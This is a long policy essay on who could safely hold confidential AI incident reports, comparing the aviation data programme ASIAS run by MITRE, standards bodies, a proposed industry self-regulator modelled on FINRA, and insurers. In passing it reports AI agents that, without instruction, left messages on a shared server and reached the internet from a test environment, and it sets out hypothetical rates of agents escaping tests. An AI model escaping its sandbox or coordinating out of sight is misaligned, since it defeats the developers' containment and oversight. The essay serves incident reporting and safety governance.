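The FAA and the airlines started the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007. The main confidential data it collects are written reports that crews file with their airlines and measurements from onboard recorders. By January 2013 it could draw on more than 136,000 written reports and data from over 9 million flights, according to *FAA’s Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. Analysts can combine a pilot's account with the recorder's measurements and radar tracks to reconstruct what happened on a flight.

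According to ASIAS, each airline keeps ownership of the data it submits, and no other participant can look at it directly. The airline signs an agreement with MITRE that covers how MITRE collects, stores, uses and shares the data. At the time of the 2013 audit, airlines removed the names of the crew and the company before submitting data. But an airline can also log in and compare its own record with the average for similar airlines, so the system must keep some track of whose data is whose, and the airlines trust MITRE to protect that link.

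MITRE does not decide alone what to study. In 2013, a board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions approved every analysis. The programme joined a wider government and industry safety team in 2024. Now a working group first assesses a possible hazard, and a joint team then decides whether to study it further.

Such a board reassures the participants, since an airline knows that nobody will examine its data on a whim. It would work less well for AI because, if four developers had seats, each would have a large say in whether the steward studied that developer's failures. A follow-up audit (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2021) also reported that the FAA still lacked a robust way to prioritize requests for analysis.

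### What the regulator can see

In 2013 only about 70 FAA accounts had access to confidential ASIAS data. Most belonged to people who managed the programme or sat on its safety teams. The inspectors who oversee airlines generally could not use the data, though an airline could choose to show an inspector its own records, and some inspectors joined approved studies under strict non-disclosure rules.

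Of 292 inspectors and analysts who knew something about ASIAS and answered the auditors' survey, 216 said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA promised in 2009 to provide these trends in 2010, then postponed them to the end of 2015. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended sharing them in anonymous form, and the FAA agreed, but in 2021 the auditors found that inspectors still did not have them.

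For a company deciding whether to report, this is the best evidence in ASIAS's favour. The same agency funds the archive and punishes airlines, yet its inspectors stayed out of the archive for years, even while auditors pressed for them to get more access. The public could find this less reassuring, because an inspector may not know that other airlines have had trouble with the type of aircraft he is checking, even though his agency has paid to find out.

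The FAA strengthened the protection in the autumn of 2026. AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* describes an order that generally exempts information volunteered through the wider safety team from freedom-of-information requests. The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification and reckless conduct, among other things. The FAA may still publish anonymous findings.

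### Who joined, and what they got for it

ASIAS is voluntary, yet nearly every large US airline joined. ASIAS says seven airlines signed agreements at the start, but the auditors put the original membership at 11. The program had 44 member airlines by 2013, which flew 95% of commercial airline operations, and 41 by September 2020, which flew 99%. More than 220 operators now take part, including some that fly business jets and helicopters.

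The terms help explain this. Business Aviation Insider, a trade association's magazine, said MITRE's position as a third party should give peace of mind to operators worried about privacy. Members also get a comparison with everyone else, which they cannot produce alone.

The first study used pooled data to find a pattern that no single airline could have seen in full. Pilots in Northern California were reporting more false or overcautious terrain alarms. Analysts used the findings to identify other places in the country with many such alarms, and an industry and government safety team adopted three measures in response. In 2014 the team adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without an accident or incident to prompt them.

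By January 2013 the programme had completed seven in-depth studies, a small output for such a large archive. Only five of the 76 improvements the safety team had identified since 2007 came from the confidential data. Some repairs were also slow, such as a new approach path at Denver that reduces the risk of collision between aircraft landing on neighbouring runways. It arrived in 2022 after about a decade of work.

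According to ASIAS's own timeline, the safety team had already reported an 83% fall in the fatal accident rate when the programme began. ASIAS therefore did not cause that fall, though it may well have helped to keep the rate low afterwards. This is a reason for caution about MITRE's statement that people credit ASIAS with "dramatically" improving the safety of American airlines.

### The collision over the Potomac

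On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Several databases contained warning signs. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) presented the NTSB's findings on the data. People had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. One tracking system recorded about 390 encounters a month in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

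The people who could have acted on this knew too little about it. The first estimates of close encounters that ASIAS gave investigators conflicted with later estimates, and "close encounter" had no standard definition. Helicopter operators did not know that their aircraft had set off collision alarms in other cockpits.

The NTSB report, as quoted by FedScoop, found that the FAA's air traffic organisation had "multiple opportunities" to identify the risk, so MITRE was not mainly to blame. But the collision shows that a country can miss a hazard recorded in a respected data programme to which nearly all its airlines belong. In a letter to the FAA, the NTSB (2026) asked for an agreed definition and a public database of close encounters. It also asked the FAA to notify those involved in a near collision in time for them to save the relevant data.

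An AI steward would need that second measure from its first day. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held half of the evidence, much as the helicopter operators and the airlines did. If a steward's analysts had to wait for a board to approve a study, they would match the two halves too late. The analysts should be free to search the archive and send warnings on their own authority, and the board could set priorities for the longer studies.

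Even official investigators have to ask before ASIAS helps them. In the Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, a participant explains that the NTSB makes an informal query and then a formal request, after which both sides form a working group at MITRE. This procedure is sensible for an archive that exists for learning, and an AI steward could copy it to help whichever body investigates serious AI accidents answer specific questions without giving it unrestricted access to the files.

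### Four developers instead of 44 airlines

ASIAS's most popular product, the comparison with an industry average, would be risky in AI because it could reveal developers' rates to their rivals. Suppose four developers report how often their agents escape a test environment, and the steward tells them the average is 5 escapes per 10,000 runs. A developer with a rate of 2 can work out that the other three average 6. If only two developers take part and the average is the same, it can work out that its rival's rate is exactly 8. By contrast, an airline learns almost nothing about any other from an average across 44 airlines.

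AI incident data would also be harder to combine than flight data. Airlines fly millions of similar flights, and their recorders measure many of the same things. Even so, MITRE had to translate the airlines' different categories into a common vocabulary. One airline captured only about 60 to 75% of its flight data each month because it had too few mechanics to download the rest. MITRE could ask for better data but not require it. AI developers run different tests on different models, and their transcripts may contain trade secrets or customers' private information. At first, a centre would learn more from reading a few dozen detailed accounts than from statistics.

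Car manufacturers may be a closer comparison, since there are far fewer of them than airlines and they compete on technology. In 2018, several agreed with the federal road safety regulator to try a similar scheme, in which MITRE combines their vehicle data with crash records. The first study examined how well automatic emergency braking prevents crashes. The scheme suggests that a small group of rivals will share sensitive data through MITRE, though volunteering for a study of brake performance is easier for a company than describing how its product broke into another company's systems.

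MITRE has used the same model for purposes that an AI developer would like much less. In a partnership against healthcare fraud that included law enforcement, it analysed data from insurers and government bodies. It also runs a data-sharing centre for the tax authorities that helps catch false refund claims. Both uses are legitimate, and the participants knew what they were joining, but a developer would want its contract to forbid MITRE from using incident reports, or what its analysts learned from them, in any work for an enforcement agency.

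### Two AI programmes that already take reports

MITRE launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 as an extension of ATLAS. An organisation can report an attack on an AI system or a failure involving one. MITRE removes the identifying details and shares the report with a trusted group of contributors. The list of collaborators at launch included Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike and JPMorgan Chase, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. MITRE does not appear to have published a running total of submissions, so outsiders cannot judge how much the scheme is used or what members have learned from it.

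The SEI announced its AI Security Incident Response Team in late 2023. The team grew out of a centre that the institute set up in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled thousands of computers. It takes reports of flaws in AI systems, checks them, and works privately with the supplier on a repair before publishing an advisory. The older centre's usual policy is to publish 45 days after it first contacts the supplier, whether or not the supplier has fixed the flaw. That deadline pushes suppliers to fix flaws that outsiders have found, but it would discourage a developer from volunteering a near miss that nobody else knew about.

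Both programmes deal mainly with security, meaning flaws in AI systems and attacks on them, so a report about the message board at OpenAI would not have fitted well in either. Neither programme was prominent in the disclosures of summer and autumn 2026. MITRE and the SEI have the forms, staff and secure computers, but they have yet to show that frontier developers will send them their most embarrassing cases.

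### One day's notice in April 2025

MITRE also runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone fixing it knows they mean the same one. The list began in 1999 and by 2024 was growing by about 40,000 entries a year. The US government pays for it through CISA, its cybersecurity agency.

On 15 April 2025 a letter to the programme's board from Yosry Barsoum, a MITRE vice-president, appeared on social media. He warned that the contract to run the list would expire the next day, and that a break in service would affect security teams and critical infrastructure. Within hours CISA used an option in the contract to extend it by 11 months. A CISA official later said that the problem had been in administering the contract and that funding had never been short.

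That explanation is only mildly comforting, because a service that security teams around the world depended on had come within a day of losing its contract, and most of its users found out from a leaked letter. That spring the administration also cancelled more than $28 million of MITRE's contracts to cut costs, and MITRE announced over 400 layoffs in Virginia.

On 16 April several members of the CVE board announced the CVE Foundation, a non-profit they had been planning for a year to end the programme's dependence on a single government sponsor. The EU's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database in May, though work on it had started well before the scare. The CVE list continued after the extension ended in March 2026. MITRE still runs it and the US government still pays for it, and the Foundation has replaced neither.

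CVE survived partly because so many people noticed it was at risk, and a new, confidential AI archive could not count on the same attention. The archive would also be harder to rescue, because a new organisation could not simply take over files that developers had entrusted to MITRE, whereas anyone can copy CVE's public list of software flaws.

The developers would also need to know who gets those files if the contract ends. The procurement rules require a sponsoring agreement to cover orderly termination and the disposal of assets. For an AI archive, that clause should require the center to return the reports to the companies or destroy them, and forbid the sponsor from keeping them. Multi-year funding would make a sudden lapse less likely, but the clause would still be needed when funding ended.

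### Choosing the sponsor

A sponsor can influence a centre before cancelling anything, because it decides which work to pay for and whether to renew the agreement. A centre with hundreds of employees on other contracts for the same agency also has reasons to avoid a quarrel. In December 2025 the White House budget director announced that the government would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, another FFRDC, and accused it of "climate alarmism". An AI steward could expect similar treatment if its yearly summary embarrassed the administration.

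The Pentagon would be the worst sponsor, although it sponsors more of the relevant expertise than any other agency. The SEI depends on the Pentagon's research and engineering office, headed by Emil Michael, for its main contract, so Anthropic would have the same doubts about sending files to the SEI as about the government reporting system Michael is designing.

Defence sponsorship could also keep lessons from reaching other developers. A report may describe a new way to break out of a protected computer system, which interests attackers as much as defenders. If the sponsor classified the centre's analysis, the centre could send it to engineers at other developers only if they had security clearances, and many of those engineers are not American citizens.

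NIST already sponsors a cybersecurity centre that MITRE operates, so it could add the archive to that centre's work. MITRE, as an outside body, could then remove the names from reports before NIST sees them, but the Commerce Department would still fund the archive. The National Science Foundation sponsors several research centres and does not regulate AI companies or buy weapons. It has little experience of running an incident archive, though MITRE could supply that. Its sponsorship also did not protect the atmospheric centre.

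Whoever sponsors the centre, each developer should sign its own agreement with it, as airlines do with MITRE, and the sponsor should agree in writing that "affairs" does not include the reports. The centre should also be free to publish its yearly summary without the sponsor's approval. ASIAS shares most of its results only with participants, which would not be enough to win the public's trust in AI.

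Foreign developers would probably not send reports to a federally funded center. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent have little reason to share accounts of their failures with an organisation that works for the Pentagon, and the Chinese government might forbid it. European companies could have similar but milder concerns. Without foreign reports, a national archive can miss failures that happen first abroad. In 2019, ASIAS searched its data for a fault in the controls of the Boeing 737 MAX, but the two crashes that revealed the problem had happened to Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines.

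Aviation dealt with this partly by setting up separate schemes. MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety* describes a project that began in 2017 with four nations and 12 aviation organisations. ASIAS also gives regional safety groups its definitions and some anonymous totals. An American AI centre could do the same with a British or Asian counterpart, so a lesson from DeepSeek could reach Google without either company's report leaving its region.

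## Could a standards body or an industry self-regulator hold the reports?

A standards body writes technical rules and leaves enforcement to governments, customers or certifiers. A self-regulator also checks its members and punishes those that break the rules, so a company that sends it a candid report may be giving it evidence against itself. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning a self-regulator for advanced AI whose intended jobs included setting rules for incident reports.

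### Who controls a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint committee on AI. The engineers' association IEEE, the European telecoms institute ETSI and the American safety organisation UL also write standards that AI companies may use.

| Body | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, one per country | Those members, and buyers of the standards |
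| IEEE | Engineers or companies that join the ballot; three-quarters must approve | Members, participants and buyers |
| ETSI | Members, mostly companies, by consensus or weighted vote | Members, with larger companies paying more; some European public money |
| UL | Committees that balance manufacturers, users, regulators and others | Largely its stake in UL Solutions, a testing company |

None of these bodies is known to run a confidential archive of AI incidents. UL comes closest, since UL Solutions keeps manufacturers' test results private and follows up complaints about products with its safety mark. But UL Solutions can also withdraw the mark, and the manufacturers are its customers. Staff at the other bodies mainly run committees, and many of the experts on those committees work for competing companies. Although these experts can usefully debate a draft standard, they should not see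 a rival's unpublished failures.

Companies can also capture a standards vote. In 1980 the American steel conduit industry recruited about 230 people to join the National Fire Protection Association and vote at its annual meeting against approving plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that Allied Tube, which had helped organise this, was not immune from competition law. AI developers could fill a committee that defines a near miss in the same way, but everyone could read the definition and object to it. Outsiders would have no way to notice that a report was missing from an archive that developers had captured.

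Standards bodies are also slow. An ISO standard commonly takes about three years, while David Robinson, a former leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to*, 2026). A steward could not wait for an international vote before designing its first reporting form.

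### What the form should ask

In *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) compared two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, by submitting an incident to each and examining their published data. The collections had only six fields in common: ID number, title, description, date, the system's developer and the organisation that deployed it. One also recorded who was harmed, while the other instead recorded the country and sector. Neither had enough detail to analyse causes. Agarwal and Nene recommended standard categories, standard fields and regular audits of the data.

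Before sharing a report, a steward would have to remove two of those six fields, the developer and the deployer, and probably make the date less precise. That would leave little except a title and a description, which are hard to count or compare. A more useful form might include signals like those OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

| Field | Entry in the original file | Version for other developers |
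|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Removed |
| First noticed | Late May 2026 | First half of 2026 |
| What the agents did | Left messages on a shared server and reached the internet | The same |
| Did anyone instruct them to? | No | No |
| Safeguard that failed | Isolation of the test environment | The same |
| Later warnings | Automated alert on 27 June | An automated alert some weeks later |
| Decision after the alert | On-call staff let the test continue | The same |

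The question about instructions distinguishes agents that an attacker has hijacked, which Hoefer notes can produce similar headlines. He also observes that the false tip to Philadelphia's police involves at least three different timelines, so the form should record separately when an event happened, when the company noticed it and when it told those affected.

Some of this work already exists. The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 expects an organisation to plan how it will tell users about incidents, but does not provide a common form for doing so. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a reporting framework with 29 criteria for AI of every kind. A steward for frontier developers would need to add questions about test environments, alerts and decisions to continue. The definitions that NIST and two other US agencies issued in October provide some of the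 vocabulary. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) says that most jurisdictions still lack standard categories and procedures for reporting AI incidents, and gives standards organisations the job of writing both.

In cybersecurity, the standards body OASIS maintains STIX, a format for describing attacks that lets one company's software read another's warning. OASIS does not collect the warnings, which banks, hospitals and others exchange through their own sector bodies. A shared format for AI incident reports would let an American and a British steward add up their totals without swapping files. It would also make an archive easier to move to a new steward if the first one lost its funding and the reporters agreed.

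### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wanted it to resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* quotes him as writing that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", since the organisation would need expert staff and a lot of computing power.

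The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic published plans too. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that all three men wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. The Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, three policy experts wrote that the industry and the administration could soon converge on a body like FINRA, and that its success would depend on design choices being made at the time.

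The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese article that relays reporting by The Information. Officials told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes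 Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

李 lists four intended jobs for SAFA: supporting outside tests of models before release, setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, accrediting auditors, and spelling out how companies should keep their earlier voluntary promises. The list does not include keeping a confidential archive. The working group had not decided who could join or whether SAFA would test models itself. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that SAFA's enforcement powers were also unsettled.

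The group had discussed well-known people for the top jobs, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, though it had not yet approached everyone on its list. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano of the OpenAI Foundation. Respected appointees could help win public trust, but the public would also need to know who could dismiss them. If the three founders shared the costs equally, each could withdraw a third of the budget by leaving.

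As far as press reports show, the companies had not publicly announced SAFA's launch by early December. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would cover risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside AI companies, among other things. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him as saying, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* judged such a law more likely after the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. SAFA could therefore end up under a government agency, and a company that sent it reports before then would want to know whether the agency would inherit them.

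### Aidan Gomez's cartel objection

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the three founders. On 13 September, two days before OpenAI confirmed the plan, he accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote in a post that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting" (quoted by Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*).

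None of the three companies is known to have answered Gomez directly. OpenAI's Sam Altman defended coordination in general that week, saying it would give the industry enough time to develop AI safely. According to CNA, he also called for a culture of transparent reporting about accidents. Neither remark addressed Gomez's question about who would write the rules.

Under the reported design, SAFA would set thresholds and evaluate only models that reached them. The planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or most developers of open models. A smaller company might therefore avoid the cost of testing, but if it later reached the threshold, it could have to follow rules that its largest competitors had written without it.

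David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, similarly criticised Amodei's proposed law as "regulatory capture". He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while firms with many small custom models cannot. According to Ya Libnan, safety advocates reply that people can download some smaller models and customise them until few safeguards remain.

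Gomez and Sacks have a stronger case against an archive than against a common incident form, which a small company could fill in with little effort. If Cohere sent a near-miss report to a body run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, those rivals might learn about Cohere's next product. The three founding companies might also learn each other's release plans, which would worry competition lawyers, especially while the companies are calling for slower development. Gomez has a commercial interest in limiting their power, but that does not reduce the risk.

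### How FINRA polices stockbrokers

FINRA is a private non-profit, formed in 2007 from the brokers' old self-regulator and the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. US law requires nearly every firm that buys and sells securities for the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one available, so a firm that left would usually have to stop serving the public. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay fees based on their revenue, staff and trading, so no single firm could severely reduce its budget by refusing to pay.

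FINRA inspects each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its investigators can demand documents and testimony, and it can bar brokers from the industry if they refuse. It can fine, suspend or expel members, and it publishes most disciplinary results. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, inspects FINRA, approves most changes to its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

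SAFA would have none of this legal support under the September plan, so a developer that disliked a fine could leave as easily as it could leave the Frontier Model Forum. Steele (2026) argues from financial history in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* that self-regulators can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's design supports this argument, since its power over members comes largely from federal law. If Congress gave SAFA similar backing, SAFA could discipline its members more effectively, but they would have more to fear from sending it candid reports.

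### Why a firm would not confess to it

FINRA already requires firms to report certain serious violations within 30 days of concluding that they committed them. It may reduce the penalty, or occasionally waive the fine, for a firm that does much more than required to report and fix the problem. This gives firms much more reason to report violations that an inspector would probably find anyway than to volunteer a near miss that nobody else has seen.

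If SAFA had existed in May 2026 and had required members to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, OpenAI's report about the agents on its shared server would have described a breach of that rule. A second report, after the June alert, would have shown that staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI's lawyers would have had good reason to keep both reports short, or to argue that neither event met the reporting threshold. Other developers would then not have received the details they needed to check their own servers.

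### Would an internal wall be enough?

A self-regulator could set up a separate confidential reporting office within its own organisation, with its own staff and computers and a rule against using its files in discipline. This would be cheaper than creating another organisation, and the office could share a few scarce technical experts with the disciplinary staff. The airline programme shows that rules can keep inspectors out of confidential data, but an outside body, MITRE, holds that programme's files. The FAA's own programme of 1975 had no such separation and failed to win pilots over.

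The Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits most American hospitals, offers a closer comparison. It asks hospitals to report serious harm to patients voluntarily. It does not normally penalise a hospital for the event itself, but a hospital that fails to analyse the event properly can put its accreditation at risk. The Commission warns that it receives reports of only a small proportion of these events. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may explain much of the underreporting, so the case does not prove that an accreditor can never win trust, but it suggests that a promise of lenient treatment does not by itself bring in many reports.

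Investment banks have also relied on internal walls, which were supposed to keep their research analysts independent of the bankers who sought business from the companies the analysts rated. In 2003 ten firms agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle charges that bankers had influenced the research. The settlement limited what the two groups could tell each other and ended the bankers' control over the analysts' pay and budgets. A reporting office at SAFA would need the same protection, because its staff could hardly refuse a request from the executive who set their salaries.

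Companies might distrust the wall even if it worked. If inspectors visited OpenAI a month after it filed a report and asked about shared servers, the company would suspect a leak. The visit might be a coincidence, but SAFA could prove that only by opening its enforcement files. NASA avoids much of this suspicion because it has no inspectors to send.

Government oversight of a self-regulator could also expose confidential reports. Federal law lets the SEC examine FINRA's records, so restricting a file to one FINRA office would not keep it from the SEC. To keep reports confidential, a law setting up a similar self-regulator for AI would have to exempt the reporting office from its supervisor's inspections. Legislators might refuse, since the supervisor is there to check that the self-regulator isn't protecting its members.

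The wall between SAFA's reporting office and its inspectors would be hardest to maintain after a disaster. FINRA's predecessor received several credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford between 2003 and 2005, years before the SEC charged him with a huge fraud, and a committee of FINRA's board later criticised how staff had handled them. If an AI agent caused serious harm and the reporting office had held a warning, few people would accept that SAFA's inspectors had been forbidden to read it. Congress or SAFA's own board would probably demand access to the rest of the archive. The wall could survive this only if the office had its own board, budget and legal protection, which would effectively make it a separate steward.

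### Write the form, leave the files elsewhere

SAFA could still help the steward by writing the report form, as long as the three founders do not control the definitions alone. Organisations that agents have harmed and smaller developers such as Cohere should have votes, and SAFA should publish each draft with the objections to it. The steward could start with a working version within months and send it to ISO or IEEE after a year or two of use. NIST could supply the definitions without seeing any reports.

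SAFA could also require each member to give its engineers a way to reach the steward, and could fine any company that lacked one or punished staff for using it. SAFA's inspectors could check this by reading the company's procedures and interviewing staff. They should not set a quota for reports, because companies would meet it with trivial ones, and they should not ask the steward what a member had filed.

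The steward's anonymous totals would help SAFA improve its other standards. If a dozen reports listed failed isolation as a cause, SAFA could tighten its rules for test environments and inspect every member for compliance, including companies that had reported nothing.

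## Would an insurer be a safe keeper of its customers' near misses?

An insurer can raise an AI developer's premium, decline to renew its policy or refuse to pay a claim, though it cannot fine the developer. It also has a strong reason to study how AI systems fail, because it pays for some of the damage. Researchers in anaesthesia used insurers' old files to find dangers that individual doctors had missed. In cybersecurity, however, insurers have mostly gone along with lawyers who discourage investigators from writing down their findings.

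### Why insurers want to know

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter rules. Insurers can also charge careful customers less. Trout expects them to reduce harm most for rare catastrophes, where market pressure does little to make companies careful. Insurers have few past claims to learn from in such cases, so near misses would be especially valuable to them.

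Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, though the company did not fund his research. He also reports the critics' examples, including insurers that charged too little to win business and others that encouraged customers to hide information.

An insurer normally hears about an event when someone demands compensation, which rarely happens after a near miss. "Claims-made" policies, which are common in liability insurance, are a partial exception. They pay for claims that arrive while the policy is in force, even if the mistake happened earlier. They also often let a customer warn the insurer about an event that may lead to a claim, so that the current policy will cover any later claim. A company in OpenAI's position on 20 July 2026 would have had good reason to warn its insurer about Hugging Face. In late May no outsider had an obvious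 claim, so the company would have gained very little by warning its insurer about the agents' message board.

### How candour can cost a company its cover

Insurers now ask AI companies for test results, records of human oversight and similar documents, and sometimes make the answers part of the policy. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, warns in Help Net Security's *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (2026) that an answer can become a warranty, a promise that, if untrue, lets the insurer refuse a claim. If a developer states in January that its test environment is sealed and reports an escape in May, the insurer may argue that the January answer was false.

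Halbreich advises companies to negotiate wording that penalises only important misstatements that someone knew to be wrong, and that prevents a misstatement from voiding the whole policy. He adds that a risk manager can more easily vouch for a company's rules than for whether staff follow them. A near-miss report often shows that staff did not follow a rule or that the rule did not work.

The danger extends to executives. David Sacks, the White House adviser, wrote that an insurer could in some circumstances use a safety issue reported inside a company to deny its directors cover against personal lawsuits, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article. He presented this as an advantage because it would help enforce the voluntary accord AI companies had signed at the White House. But directors who believe an insurer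 could do this might want staff to report fewer safety issues.

An AI developer's insurer can have a conflict of interest that a doctor's insurer does not. The same insurer may cover both the developer and thousands of businesses that use the developer's models. If OpenAI confidentially reported a flaw in one of its models, the insurer would have a financial reason to raise those businesses' premiums or stop covering their use of that model. Either step could reveal the flaw to anyone watching premiums and coverage.

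### A near miss and a $10 million premium

Suppose a developer pays $10 million a year for insurance, and one of its agents escapes from a test without doing any harm. The developer can tell its insurer, whose experts would help to fix the flaw. These invented figures describe the choice:

- The chance of a serious escape in the next three years is 10% if the developer stays silent and 5% if it gets help.
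- A serious escape would cost $60 million, of which the developer pays the first $20 million and the insurer pays $40 million.
- Preparing the report costs $0.2 million in staff and legal time.
- The insurer responds to the report by raising the premium by 15% for three years, or $4.5 million in total.
- If a serious escape happens anyway, there is an even chance that the insurer uses the report to refuse the claim.

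The help saves the developer an expected $1 million (5 percentage points × $20 million), but the risk of a refused claim costs it the same amount (5% × 50% × $40 million).

| Effect on the developer, in $ million | No pledge | Insurer will not use the report in pricing | Insurer will not use it in pricing or claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of an escape | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Preparing the report | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
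| Higher premiums | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of a refused claim | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **−4.7** | **−0.2** | **+0.8** |

A developer will stay silent about near misses unless its insurer agrees not to use the reports in underwriting or claims. The insurer could meet this condition by pledging, roughly, not to use a near-miss report, or anything it learns from one, to set a price, decide on renewal or contest a claim.

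The insurer should be willing to offer this pledge. Its expected losses fall by $2 million if the developer accepts help, and it would never have received the $4.5 million in premiums it gives up, because the developer would not report without the pledge. But once the insurer has the report, it would make more money by breaking the pledge. A breach would cost the developer $5.5 million, so the developer should stay silent if it thinks the chance of a breach is above about 15%.

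If the lesson in this example is shared and three other developers with the same flaw make the same repair, they and their insurers together reduce their expected losses by another $9 million. Neither the developer that reported nor an insurer that covers only that developer gets any of this. An insurer that covered all four would save $8 million, so it would have a good reason to warn the others.

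The pledge also removes one of the main arguments for choosing an insurer, that it can charge careful customers less. The insurer would have to set prices from evidence it gathered itself. Insurers already gather some of this evidence, often using simulated tests to estimate an AI system's error rate before they agree to cover it.

### What old claims taught anaesthetists

In the mid-1980s American anaesthetists were paying high premiums for malpractice insurance, and their professional society wanted to know what was going wrong. It started the Anesthesia Closed Claims Project, which Frederick Cheney led at the University of Washington. Practising anaesthetists visited insurers' offices and read the files of claims that had ended in a payment, a verdict or a withdrawal. They recorded each case on a standard form that left out the names of patients and doctors.

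Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 healthy patients whose hearts had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Most anaesthetists would never have seen such a case, and one who had might have put it down to bad luck. By 1990 they had 1,541 claims, of which 522 involved breathing problems. The patient died or suffered brain damage in 85% of those cases, and the reviewers thought better monitoring would have prevented most of them.

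The society made pulse oximeters, finger clips that measure oxygen in the blood, a standard part of anaesthesia from 1990. It soon added a carbon dioxide check to confirm that a breathing tube was in the windpipe, and in 1993 it published guidelines for patients who are hard to intubate. The collection later passed 10,000 claims.

The project supported these changes but did not cause all of them, since many hospitals were already buying the monitors. Cheney and his colleagues reported in 2006 that the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage had fallen between 1975 and 2000, but the fall did not seem linked to the spread of the new monitors.

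Researchers still use insurers' files in this way. *Analysis of Closed Claims in Cardiovascular Medicine* draws on claims from 2010 to 2024 held by The Doctors Company, a doctor-owned insurer. For *The risk of fatal bleeding complications in jugular catheterization*, staff at the insurer Sompo Japan removed identifying details before the researchers saw any file. The study then compares the claims with deaths reported to Japan's medical accident investigation system, so it draws on two sources with different gaps.

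Insurers could open these closed claim files at little risk because a doctor's candid statement could no longer change the result of the case. But relying on closed claims limits the precedent's use for AI near misses, which seldom lead to a claim. Claims also take years to close, and by then a developer would have replaced the model several times. Closed claims could still be useful to an AI steward as a second source on serious accidents.

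### A mutual that bills every member for one member's accident

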